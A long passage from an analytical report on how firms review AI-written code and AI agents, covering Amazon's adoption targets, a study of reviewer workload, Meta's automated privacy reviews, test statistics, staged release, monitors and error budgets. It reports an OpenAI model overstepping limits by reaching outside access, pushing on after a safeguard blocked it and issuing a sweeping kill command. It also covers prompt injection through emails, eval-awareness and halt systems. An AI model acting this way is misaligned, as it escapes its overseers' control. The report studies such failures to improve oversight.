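Amazon takes reliability seriously. It grades outages by severity, discusses them every week, and has held formal reviews of what went wrong, called Correction of Error, for more than two decades. It added safeguards after the December event even though no customer had complained.

Amazon had a numerical goal for how many people used its agent, but according to Treadwell, the safeguards for using it were not fully established in March. No comparable safety goal has become public, such as one for the share of agents with more permissions than their tasks need. Teams that were short of time knew their managers would ask about use of the agent rather than safety.

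Under pressure to use AI, employees reportedly ran agents on pointless tasks to climb Kirorank, an unofficial leaderboard that ranked them by how many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) they used. Amazon shut the leaderboard down in May, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*. In October, Terk Terkowitz, a senior engineer in the stores business, published new guidance that called counts of tokens and lines of code "deeply flawed" measures of productivity. It also told engineers to document why when AI does not help with their work, and described this as "a finding, not a failing". Bishop (2026), in *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*, reported that the revised role guidelines emphasise results for customers over how much AI engineers use.

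Amazon has kept its adoption figures, however. Terkowitz wrote that they still "correlate well with the outputs that matter", and he encouraged managers to compare their heaviest users with their lightest. This is defensible, since there is now good evidence that engineers who use AI heavily produce more. But the October guidance corrects how Amazon measures productivity, and a manager could follow it perfectly without knowing what her team's agents are able to delete.

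### What a senior-only rule would do to the seniors

Whether or not Amazon adopted the sign-off rule, other firms may copy it, which could give their senior engineers much more to review. Suppose a team has two senior engineers and eight junior or mid-level ones, and each submits 20 changes a month. If they share the reviewing equally, each reviews 20 changes a month, or 40 once AI tools double everyone's output. If, at that doubled output, only the seniors may approve the other eight engineers' changes, they must review 320 a month, or 160 each, which is eight times the original load. At 20 minutes a change and 20 working days a month, each senior would spend more than two and a half hours a day on reviews.

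Doubling output adds only 20 changes to each senior's monthly load, and the rule then adds another 120. The seniors are also the people the firm most needs to design systems and handle outages. As in the earlier queue example, waiting times would grow much faster than the load once the seniors were nearly at capacity. DORA's survey found no evidence that more formal approval was linked to fewer failures.

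The best test of what happens to reviewers comes from a different company, a mid-sized software firm studied by He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer announced that he wanted to double productivity with AI within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per engineer. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The firm supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

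Output did double, in the tenth month. Reviewing changed as well:

| | Before the target | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer commented | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an automated reviewer checked | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of changes grew 3.1 times, partly because the firm had more developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved twice as many without comment. It seems unlikely that reviewers found time to read twice as much code and had no more to say about it, though a silent approval may follow a careful reading that found no problems.

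The firm did not get faster at careful review either. Among changes that received a comment from a person, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before output rose, 114 hours at the peak and about 73 hours in 2026. Overall times fell because fewer changes went through that kind of review. He and colleagues conclude that the firm kept up by sending work around human reviewers.

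This happened at a firm that had enlarged its pool of reviewers by half. A senior-only rule would shrink the pool as output grew, so reviewers would probably drift towards silent approval faster. Amazon had also laid off about 30,000 corporate employees between October 2025 and January 2026, although Roytburg does not say how many were senior engineers.

### Did less review make the software worse?

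The study found that the share of changes that engineers later reversed fell slightly across the company and did not rise for individual developers after they started using AI. In the two weeks after merging a change written by AI, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same code repository. Changes written by AI also got about 9% more human comments than the same developer's other changes of similar size in the same month, which suggests that reviewers were not approving them without checking.

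These figures are evidence against the worry. They suggest that much of the human review that disappeared had not been catching the faults that make engineers reverse a change, or that the automated reviewers caught those faults instead. On these figures, an organisation that required a person to read every change would have spent many hours on reviews with little benefit.

He and colleagues caution that the firm itself labelled which changes used AI, and may have used AI for the safer ones. Counting reversals and quick fixes also doesn't capture slow damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. Reversals per developer still rose by a factor of about 1.4, because there were many more changes. Bug fixes per developer rose by a factor of 2.6, against 1.8 for all changes. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

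A more serious limitation for Amazon's case is that reversals measure common faults, while the December and March events were rare. Suppose a firm merges 100,000 changes a year, and weaker review doubles the number that cause a serious outage from five to ten. The share of changes that engineers reverse would rise by only 0.005 percentage points, too little to notice. The flat reversal rate in the study is therefore compatible with twice as many serious outages, and also with no harm at all.

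Open-source projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review at 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024. The rate for changes written with AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. But people reviewed only about half of these operators' changes even in early 2024, before agents were common, so agents seem to have worsened an existing habit.

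### Which changes need a senior engineer

The reported rule would have selected changes by the tool that produced them and the rank of the person who used it, both weak indicators of risk. By the end of He and colleagues' study, about 90% of the firm's changes carried the AI label, so a rule for AI-assisted changes would have covered nearly all of them. At Amazon, the rule would have covered more changes as the company approached its own 80% goal.

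Orosz suggests that less experienced engineers may have trusted AI output too much, which would justify the rule's focus on rank. This is plausible for the March incident with the old wiki, where a senior engineer might have known that the page was wrong. But no published account gives the rank of the engineers in either case. The rule also probably covered only changes that engineers submit for approval, in which case it would not have stopped the December deletion, which the agent made directly on a live system.

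The 90-day reset took a better approach by selecting changes according to the damage they could do. If 5% of the 320 monthly changes in the example above touched a critical system, both seniors could spend an hour reviewing each of those 16, which would take each senior two working days a month. Their colleagues could review the rest, or the firm could decide in advance, as He and colleagues recommend, which kinds of change may go out without human review.

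## Can most reviews be automated, as Meta has tried?

A firm that closely reviews only its riskier changes needs a reliable way to identify them. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, uses software for much of this sorting. The company reviews an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices a month, according to its *Privacy progress update*, and a regulator requires many of these reviews.

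### What the regulator ordered

In 2012, Facebook, as Meta was then called, settled a privacy case with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. The settlement required a privacy programme covering current and future products (FTC, 2024). In 2019, the government sued, alleging that Facebook had misled users about their control over their data and had not maintained an adequate programme. Without admitting the allegations, Facebook paid $5 billion and accepted the stricter terms in the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020).

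Before Meta introduces any new or modified product that uses people's information, it must carry out a privacy review. The review must assess the risks, the safeguards and what users are told, and Meta must record whether it approved the product, approved it with conditions or rejected it. Some products need a longer written statement, including those that are completely new, those for minors, and those that handle health, financial or biometric information. An agent that pays invoices would probably need one.

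The longer statement must list any known safeguard that would have reduced the risk but that Meta did not adopt, and explain why. Such a list is unusually useful, and Microsoft's account of Copilot Cowork, for example, does not have one.

The order also gives Meta's reviewers some protection. Every quarter, the compliance officers must send a report on the reviews to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and to an outside assessor. The assessor examines the whole programme every two years for 20 years and may not rely mainly on management's word. Meta can remove the assessor or the chief privacy officer for product only if a committee of independent directors agrees.

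But the order does not require a person to do the reviews. It also covers only users' information, so Meta could stop checking whether new features spread falsehoods and still comply.

In the first assessment, which covered the programme's first six months, the consulting firm Protiviti found "gaps and weaknesses" and said that substantial additional work was needed, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Based on these findings, the FTC proposed in 2023 that Meta stop releasing new or modified products until an assessor was satisfied with its privacy programme, Fortune (2023) reported.

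Meta (2024) replied that the assessor had found the key foundations of an effective programme in place. It said that most of the gaps were in procedures that went beyond the order, that it had since fixed all the gaps, and that the FTC had not linked any of them to actual harm to a user. Meta is right that an assessor who looks hard at a large new programme will always find gaps. The lack of proven harm is weaker evidence in its favour, because people rarely learn which company's lapse exposed their data.

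Meta and the FTC are still arguing about whether the FTC may change the order. An appeals court ruled on May 16, 2025 that the trial court had kept its jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Mealey's *D.C. Circuit* (2025). MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt* (2026) reports that the government asked the appeals court in April 2026 to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop the FTC. Meta's lawyer was still contesting the FTC's authority that autumn. The 2020 terms seem to remain in force.

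### The instant decision

Until 2025, people did almost all of Meta's reviews and had to approve product updates before they reached billions of users. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, uses internal documents to describe a new process. The product team fills in a questionnaire and in most cases receives an "instant decision" listing the areas of risk and the requirements the team must meet. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met them. Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments in this way.

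A person still reviews some projects, such as those that involve new risks or where the team wants more feedback. But according to the slide that NPR saw, the product team usually decides whether to ask for a human review. That is a bigger change than the automation, because it lets teams choose whether a person reviews their work.

Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing them, and that human experts would still handle "novel and complex issues". NPR's documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews of AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland. This exception suggests that Meta thought the new process might not satisfy the EU's strict rules for online platforms, though it may only have wanted to avoid a legal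 argument.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts" and that Meta does not mainly judge them on privacy. He said that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Meta says that privacy is a core part of how it evaluates engineering teams. Both accounts can be true, since an engineer can have a privacy goal while her bonus depends mostly on launching products.

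Krieger did not object to automation itself and thought Meta could streamline its reviews up to a point. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for ten years, said software could cut duplicated work as long as people checked the software. Software that copies one answer onto several reviewers' forms saves time without weakening the review.

*Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025), by two lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, rejects automated review entirely. It argues that an AI system trained on Meta's past approvals will copy Meta's past tolerance for risk, and that it cannot recognise new risks. The first argument is strong for a model trained on old decisions, but it does not apply to software that follows rules people have written. The second goes too far, because AI models now regularly find security flaws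 that people have missed. The third argument, that executives remain accountable for a decision whoever or whatever makes it, holds for both kinds of system.

### What has happened since

Nine days after NPR's report, Meta denied using AI to make decisions about risk, according to *Meta denies using AI in risk decisions* (Figueiredo, 2025). By March 2026, it was describing a review programme "with AI at its core". In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026), Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, wrote that in most cases AI does a first pass while experts check its accuracy, and that people make the rules. He described AI that fills in forms, finds the legal requirements that apply to a product, and scans proposals and code for problems while engineers are still writing them. He wants manual work to be "the fallback".

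The two statements are consistent if AI fills in the form and a fixed set of rules then produces the decision. Meta has not published enough to show whether it works that way. Whether rules or a model makes the decision matters a lot to an auditor, who can read a rule to see what it will do but can only test a model's judgement on examples.

Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its privacy and risk teams in October 2025, according to Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, which relied on a memo obtained by Business Insider. In the memo, Protti wrote that a "more consistent and automated process" had made compliance more accurate, so Meta no longer needed as many roles in some areas. Meta did not say how many people it laid off, according to Shibu (2025) in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*. Another version of Meta's *Privacy Progress Update*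 says that over 3,000 people focus mainly on privacy, so the cuts were perhaps 3% of them, but Meta has not said how many of the 3,000 review products.

Regulators have reacted cautiously. In a letter titled *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act* (2025), the charity Molly Rose Foundation asked the British communications regulator Ofcom to declare that assessments produced mainly by automation would not normally meet the legal standard of "suitable and sufficient". Ofcom said it was reviewing the concerns and that the staff who complete, review and approve a risk assessment must sign it. The signatures at least let investigators identify those staff. In September, the Molly Rose Foundation (2025) formally asked Ofcom to consider investigating Meta's risk assessments.

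U.S. senators accused Meta of cutting staff who worked on reviews that the FTC requires, PYMNTS reported. The FTC does not appear to have said publicly whether an instant decision counts as a review under its order. If the agency accepts such decisions without asking what the software examined, it will be treating a symbol of compliance as compliance itself, much as the judges in Edelman's study did.

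Most of what is known about the system's performance comes from Meta, and a recent court ruling gives reason to be careful about the company's statements on privacy. A New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for lying about its data practices, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The ruling concerned Meta's public statements and does not show that the automated reviews work badly. *After a $25 Billion Deception Ruling* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) cites the ruling in calling for stronger federal oversight of products such as Muse, Meta's AI agent.

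### A thousand changes

Neither Meta nor its critics have published how many risky products the software clears. An invented example can show what the answer depends on. Suppose a company makes 1,000 product changes a month, 50 of them seriously risky. Software reads the forms, sends 100 changes to people and immediately clears the other 900. The 100 include 45 of the 50 risky changes, a catch rate of 90%, so five risky changes go out without human review.

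That is a good result because only 0.6% of the cleared changes are risky, compared with 5% of all changes, and 900 teams did not have to wait. If the catch rate falls to 80%, ten risky changes are released undetected.

This assumes that the forms are accurate. If a team describes a risky change as a harmless one, the software will probably clear it however good its rules are. The table shows how many of the 50 risky changes nobody sees, if the software clears every change that a team has misdescribed:

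| Risky changes that teams describe accurately | Software catches 80% of these | Software catches 90% | Software catches 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 10 unseen | 5 unseen | 1 unseen |
| Four in five | 18 | 14 | 11 |
| Three in five | 26 | 23 | 21 |

When one risky change in five has a misleading form, improving the software from 90% to 98% would catch only three more risky changes, while making all the forms accurate would catch nine more. A company in that position should spend its money on the forms.

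This can happen even when teams are honest. An engineer who doesn't know that the invoice agent inherits the bookkeeper's permissions will say in good faith that it cannot edit bank details. Instant decisions also make dishonesty easier. A team that gets an unwelcome result can change one answer and resubmit within a minute, whereas a human reviewer would remember the first version. The company could keep every draft and have a person review any form where a risky answer was changed to a safe one.

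It would be better still to ask teams fewer questions and have software read an agent's permissions from its settings, which are accurate even if the team is mistaken. Protti's system, which fills in documents and scans code, may work partly this way. If the AI instead fills in the form from the team's description, it will repeat the team's mistakes.

### Compared with tired people

Without triage, reviewers usually have too much to read, and they miss things too. Suppose the company's reviewers have 500 hours a month. If they read all 1,000 changes, they have half an hour for each and spot 60% of the serious risks. If the software picks out 100 changes for them to read in the same 500 hours, they have five hours for each and spot 95% of the serious risks in those changes.

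| Arrangement | Time for each change a person reads | Risky changes found | Risky changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read all 1,000 | 30 minutes | 30 | 20 |
| Software picks 100, reviewers keep their 500 hours | 5 hours | 43 | 7 |
| Software picks 100, company cuts reviewers to 50 hours | 30 minutes | 27 | 23 |

With the same staff, triage does much better than the tired reviewers. It would still do better if the software caught only 32 of the 50 risky changes. It would also do better if one risky change in five had a misleading form, since reviewers under triage would then find about 34 of the 50.

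The advantage disappears if the company cuts the reviewers' hours in proportion to the number of changes they read. The reviewers are then as rushed as before, and they don't see the five changes that the software missed. The company has saved 450 hours but made its customers slightly less safe than when tired people read everything. That trade may be reasonable for minor changes, such as the colour of a button, but the company should not describe it as better review.

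Outsiders can't tell which of the last two rows Meta is closer to. Protti says automation lets experts concentrate on new and high-impact cases, which would be the second row, but the memo about needing fewer roles points towards the third. Meta could settle this by publishing how many hours its reviewers spent on each manual review before and after the change.

The 60% and 95% are guesses, and nobody has measured such rates for product reviews. The general pattern is still likely, because reviewers at the firm He and colleagues studied responded to their growing workload with silent approvals.

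Software's errors are also more consistent than people's. A tired reviewer might miss the lack of a payment cap on Monday and notice it on Tuesday. If the software has no rule about an agent's memory, it will clear every agent that a fraudster could mislead by planting notes there, until somebody adds a rule. It will then apply that rule in every review.

A large enough audit of the cleared changes could reveal a gap like this. Suppose an auditor reads 100 of the 900 cleared changes, chosen at random, and recognises every serious risk she sees. Her chance of reading at least one of the five risky changes is only about 45%. A month with no findings is therefore weak evidence that few risky changes were cleared. The company would need several months of audits, or a sample weighted towards agents and other powerful products, before it could trust its catch rate.

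### Which parts of an agent's review suit software

Software is best at checks with a definite answer that somebody can state in advance. For the invoice agent, these include:

- whether the agent has any permission that it did not use last month
- whether the payment system still rejects anything above $1,000
- how many of 2,000 known hostile emails the agent obeys
- whether an exception to a rule has passed its expiry date.

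Software can repeat these checks for every new version, while a person would be slow and soon get bored. This suits a product whose permissions keep changing. Software can also enforce some rules directly. Meta describes restrictions built into its infrastructure that let engineers use data only for permitted purposes, so an engineer can't break the rule by forgetting it.

Software can also check for some dangers that a form about a single change would not reveal. Suppose one team lets the invoice agent open attachments from unknown senders, and a month later another team lets it edit supplier records. Each change looks modest, but together they let a stranger's document alter a bank account number. A program that examines all of the agent's permissions after each change could block any version in which text from strangers can lead to an action that moves money, but only if someone has already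 thought of that combination.

Software cannot look up the answers to other questions, such as whether the agent should have access to a bank account at all, whether a bookkeeper who faces sixty approvals a morning will read any of them, or whether a loss of $1,000 a week is acceptable to a business with four employees. The first two depend on how people behave, and the third on whose money is at stake. Someone also has to be accountable for the decision if it goes wrong.

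An AI model could offer an opinion on all three, but the evidence so far on the quality of such opinions is discouraging. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models would pick the same proposal as experts from each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (Sarah Wang, 2026) reported a rerun in November in which two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

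With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed every time would typically score within about five points of 50%, so even the best model's 60% is only modest evidence of any skill, and a score slightly below half may be bad luck. The test measures agreement with experts, who don't always agree with one another, and does not measure whether a proposal would have worked. It also covers only research plans, whereas a model that reviews an agent can run it, attack it and read its logs, which gives it much more evidence than a written proposal does.

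Still, choosing between two proposals is quite similar to deciding whether a product team's case for launching is good enough. Models that had improved greatly at mathematics and programming were no better at choosing between proposals, so a firm should not assume that the next model will be. For now, a model should not give the final verdict on a safety case.

A model can do more useful work by looking for flaws in a safety case. In the earlier safety case for the invoice agent, it might well notice that an approved supplier could send fifty $1,000 invoices in one night. A reviewer can confirm that in a minute, so it hardly matters if the model's other nine objections are silly. If the model instead reports that the risk is acceptable, she would have to redo the review herself to know whether it is right.

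A reviewing model can also be manipulated through the text it reads. The product team can learn which phrases lead to approval, and an agent's logs may contain a fraudster's hidden instructions, which could mislead the reviewing model as easily as they misled the agent. The checks that decide whether a launch goes ahead should therefore use settings and test results where possible.

Meta says that when a new product, including some AI products, falls outside its existing requirements, senior experts decide what to do and the company then turns their decision into a requirement. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but the rule can end up applied to products that the expert's reasoning doesn't fit. Suppose an expert approves the invoice agent because it pays only approved payees and never more than $1,000 at a time. The software then clears a payroll agent that meets both conditions.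 But the payroll agent's payees are staff, who can change their own bank details online, so a fraudster with one stolen password can redirect a salary. The approval was correct for invoices because only a person who had telephoned the supplier could change an account number, but nobody wrote that condition into the rule. The firm can guard against this by recording the reasons with each rule and having a person review the first product that uses the rule in a new setting.

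## How can review continue once an agent is in use?

Suppose the invoice agent has passed its review. The approval covers one version of the agent with one set of permissions and is based on a few weeks of tests. The agent then starts work for thousands of businesses, and no practical amount of testing could have shown how often it would go wrong.

### What a clean set of tests can prove

If testers give the invoice agent 300 realistic tasks and it does no harm in any of them, its true rate of harm could still be as high as 1%, with 95% confidence. This estimate uses the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at 3/n when nothing has gone wrong in n cases and holds for more than about 30 cases. Surgeons face the same problem when a new operation has not yet injured anyone. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the formula, which they credit to Hanley, in *Probability of adverse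 events that have not yet occurred*.

If an agent fails on a share p of its tasks, and the tasks are independent, the chance of n tasks in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be near 1%, because an agent with that rate would pass all 300 tests about one time in 20. At that rate, it would fail about 10,000 times in a million tasks.

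Most agents that pass 300 tests are probably much better than that, but the tests alone can't show it. If customers give the agent 200,000 tasks a month, the rule works out as follows:

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 2 |

Software can run 30,000 tests quickly, but the rule holds only if the tests resemble the real work. If testers make 30,000 variations on the same 50 invoices, they have something closer to 50 tests. Fraudsters will write emails that no tester thought of. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, which OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) calls "eval-awareness".

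Even a perfect test result would apply only to the version tested. A month later, the supplier may replace the underlying model, an engineer may connect the agent to a new payment service, and a customer may give the bookkeeper (and so the agent) access to payroll.

### What OpenAI's tests missed

In 2026, OpenAI gave a limited group of staff a model that could work on one problem for hours or days, and monitored how they used it. The model failed in some ways that OpenAI's tests before staff use had not captured.

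Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept trying. In one case, staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's public instructions asked for results on GitHub. It followed the public instructions, although its environment should have blocked outside access. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and carried on after a safeguard blocked it. It told the user that it was doing so.

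According to OpenAI, many controls for AI assistants check one action at a time, and a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would have approved. The invoice agent could lead to such a result without breaking any rule. For example, it might update a supplier's telephone number because an email asks it to. A week later, another email gives new bank details, and the bookkeeper telephones the supplier to check them, as the policy requires. The new number connects her to the fraudster, who confirms the details.

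OpenAI paused staff access and turned the failures into new tests. It had also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them. It then built a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it so the user can decide whether to continue. Staff tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited access. By July 20, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

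This was a substantive review, since it changed what staff could use and how. But the account comes from OpenAI itself, and press reports such as Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, rely on it. OpenAI did not publish how many people used the model, how long the pause lasted, what share of bad actions the monitor caught, or who decided to stop and restart. Some of the "low-severity" cases also deserve reassessment. In one, the model issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine, and it did no damage only because the command timed out.

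The pause could not undo everything, either. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other people competing on the benchmark had already copied the method, and six later record entries cite it. Nobody minded much, because the method was only a faster way to train a small model. Closing the page would also have been too late if the agent had posted a customer's bank records.

### Releasing in stages

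OpenAI could stop the long-running model easily because few people had it. A firm can plan for an easy stop by releasing an agent in stages. Before the first stage, the product team and the reviewer write down who is in the group, how many tasks it must complete, what result would stop the release, and who decides whether to move to the next stage.

A larger group also reveals rarer faults. The table gives the chance of seeing a fault at least once in a month, if the invoice agent handles 200,000 tasks a month at full release:

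| Share of customers | Tasks in the month | Fault in 1 task per 1,000 | Fault in 1 per 10,000 | Fault in 1 per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 86% | 18% | 2% |
| 10% | 20,000 | Almost certain | 86% | 18% |
| All | 200,000 | Almost certain | Almost certain | 86% |

A month without failures among 1% of customers is therefore good evidence against a common fault but almost none against a rare one. By the rule of three, 2,000 tasks without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.15%, or 300 failures in the first month of full release. A team that goes straight from 1% to all customers skips the step most likely to find the one-in-10,000 fault while it could harm only a few customers.

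The figures are also correct only if somebody notices each failure at once. A business usually discovers a false payment when the real supplier complains, perhaps 30 days later. If each stage lasts two weeks, the team will widen access before it knows whether the previous stage produced false payments.

Pilot customers also tend to be volunteers with tidy accounts and an interest in the product, so the second group should include some with messy records and careless habits. Even a more varied pilot will not reveal attacks that begin once the agent is popular, because fraudsters have little reason to study a tool that only 40 firms use.

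A staged release can easily become a formality if the firm fixes the dates in advance. If a firm plans to release an agent to 10% of customers on June 1 and to everyone on July 1, and no result would change those dates, the stages only delay the launch.

### When an approval should lapse

After full release, the firm needs to know which changes make the original approval out of date. Under OpenAI's governance framework, the company must update its risk report on a model if the model's abilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Automated monitoring, employees and users can all flag an incident, and a response team then investigates the cause and contains the damage.

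For the invoice agent, the firm might require a fresh review after any of these:

- a new version of the underlying model
- a new tool or permission
- a new type of customer, such as hospitals
- a harmful action in use, or a published attack on a similar agent
- six months without a review.

The last one catches slow changes that nobody thought worth reporting, such as fraudsters' improving methods.

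Each trigger also adds work for the reviewers. If the firm has 40 agents and the supplier updates their model four times a year, that adds 160 reviews a year, or about three a week. The review team in the earlier example could complete 10 a week and already received eight, so its queue would keep growing, and product teams would start looking for reasons why their changes did not need review.

The firm can review only what changed. Each night, software compares the agent's settings with the approved ones. It also reruns the tests on each new version before release. If the agent does as well as before and has no new permissions, the version goes out. A person reviews it only if the results are worse or the agent can now take an action that nobody can reverse. Forty model updates would then require perhaps five short reviews.

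Triggers that depend on judgement, such as the rule that OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model, are harder to enforce. On July 25, 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that some AI safety experts thought the models that broke into Hugging Face might already have crossed OpenAI's own limits. Two weeks later, OpenAI found that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. Careful people could disagree for weeks about whether Hugging Face was well defended enough for the break-in to count, and the framework leaves the decision to OpenAI, which loses most from a halt. There is much less to argue about when the trigger is an event, such as an agent reaching the internet. Firms should define triggers as events where they can, and use judgement to decide what happens after the halt.

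### Monitors that can stop an agent

In August 2026 OpenAI adopted a rule that a flagged process stops unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). This helps because the person on call, who may be unsure or asleep, no longer has to take responsibility for stopping the work.

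The rule depends on a working mechanism, and OpenAI's failed on September 20. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the timeline behind the September pause. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent first got an answer from the outside chatbot, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued until staff ended it by hand, about two and a half hours after the alert.

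OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central halt system, announced in November, that tracks the company's research jobs. A monitoring model reads the reasoning and actions of the model doing the work and, depending on the risk, either alerts staff or pauses the job itself. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), the monitor pauses a job by sending its identification number to Control Room. When the job next requests output from the model, Control Room checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. The stop can take up to 35 seconds because the system stores permissions briefly instead of looking them up every time. If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, all requests are refused. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research, while the company's public products have separate shutdown arrangements.

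At 200,000 tasks a month, the invoice agent completes about 280 an hour, so a response as slow as September's, counted from the first bad action, would let through roughly 750 tasks. With the same 12-minute alert and a 35-second stop, it would let through about 60. Almost all of the remaining time is detection, so a faster monitor would reduce that number further than an instant stop would.

Monitors also raise false alarms. Suppose 20 of the month's 200,000 tasks are harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of these along with 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise 18 true alarms and about 2,000 false ones. Checking them all at ten minutes each would take two people the whole month, and they would learn that nearly every alarm is false. The on-call staff who let OpenAI's tests continue in June may also have learned to expect false alarms.

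A firm can match the monitor's response to the strength of the signal. For a weak signal, the monitor pauses one session and asks the customer whether to continue, as OpenAI's monitor for the long-running model does. This causes little disruption, but a bookkeeper who approves payments without checking them may treat these requests the same way. For a strong signal, such as payments from 15 customers to the same new account in an hour, the monitor stops the agent for all customers and alerts a person.

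The team should decide before launch what the agent may still do when its monitor is down. If a payroll agent stops on payday, employees don't get paid, whereas a research lab loses only computing time when its halt system fails and everything stops. The invoice agent could go on reading invoices and preparing payments for a person to send. The team should also practise the halt, because an agent that stops after paying a supplier but before recording the payment may pay again when it restarts. An executive order that California's governor signed on September 18 tells officials to promote a "kill switch" for frontier models and to check regularly that it works. Stan reports that experts have doubts about such switches because large models run in many data centres, some of which the developer may not control.

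### Error budgets

Monitoring deals with single events, but a firm also has to decide how many small failures it will tolerate before the product team must stop adding features. Google's engineers have a method for this, which grew out of a common disagreement. Site reliability engineers, who keep Google's services running, would prefer fewer changes, while product teams want to release new features. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes.

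The product team and the reliability engineers agree on a target in advance, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, which the product team can use for the risks of new releases. GitLab, a software company that borrowed the idea, quotes Google's description of the budget as "a clear, objective metric" in *Engineering Error Budgets*. In Google Cloud's worked examples, software first warns the reliability engineers that the target is in danger. If they can't fix the problem alone, they bring in the developers. If the budget runs out and nobody has found the cause, the reliability engineers block releases. Google Cloud (2018) calls a freeze on new features the "canonical response" when bad releases have exceeded the budget, but says it can be seen as a last resort.

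Google's policy also requires an investigation after any incident that uses more than 20% of a four-week budget, and the investigation must produce at least one top-priority repair. If the two sides disagree about the calculation or what to do as a result, the chief technology officer decides.

For the invoice agent, the firm could count irreversible actions that nobody approved, such as sending money or deleting records. If it allows one per 10,000 tasks and the agent handles 200,000 tasks a month, the monthly budget is 20. The firm would investigate any single fault that causes more than four such actions. After the twenty-first action, the team may release repairs but no new features or permissions until the agent is back within its budget.

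The budget would have caught the slow rise in payments to unknown accounts in the earlier example. At this volume, June's rate comes to 60 such payments, which would have frozen releases no matter how reasonable the memo was.

An agent whose true failure rate was exactly one in 10,000 would still exceed its budget of 20 failures in about 44% of months by chance. At half that rate, it would do so less than once in 500 months. A sensible team therefore aims well below the limit, and Google's worked examples assume a service that normally uses half its budget. Small products can't use this method, because at 2,000 tasks a month the budget is a fifth of one failure, and a single failure exceeds it whether the agent is good or bad.

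The product team can also raise its failure budget by changing what counts as a task. If it decides that reading an email is a separate task, 200,000 tasks might become a million, and the budget would rise from 20 failures to 100 without any change in the agent. The reviewer should therefore decide what counts as a task. She also needs a way to find failures that customers don't report, such as checking a random sample of payments each month, because a team that finds only half of its failures could have 40 before it recorded 20.

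Freezing new features suits Google because changes cause most of its outages. But an agent can get worse even if its developers change nothing, because fraudsters can find a new trick. A freeze would leave the agent just as vulnerable, with all its permissions. An agent that exceeds its error budget should therefore also lose some permissions. The invoice agent, for example, might lose the ability to pay without approval until its error rate falls.

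### Failures that nobody can afford once

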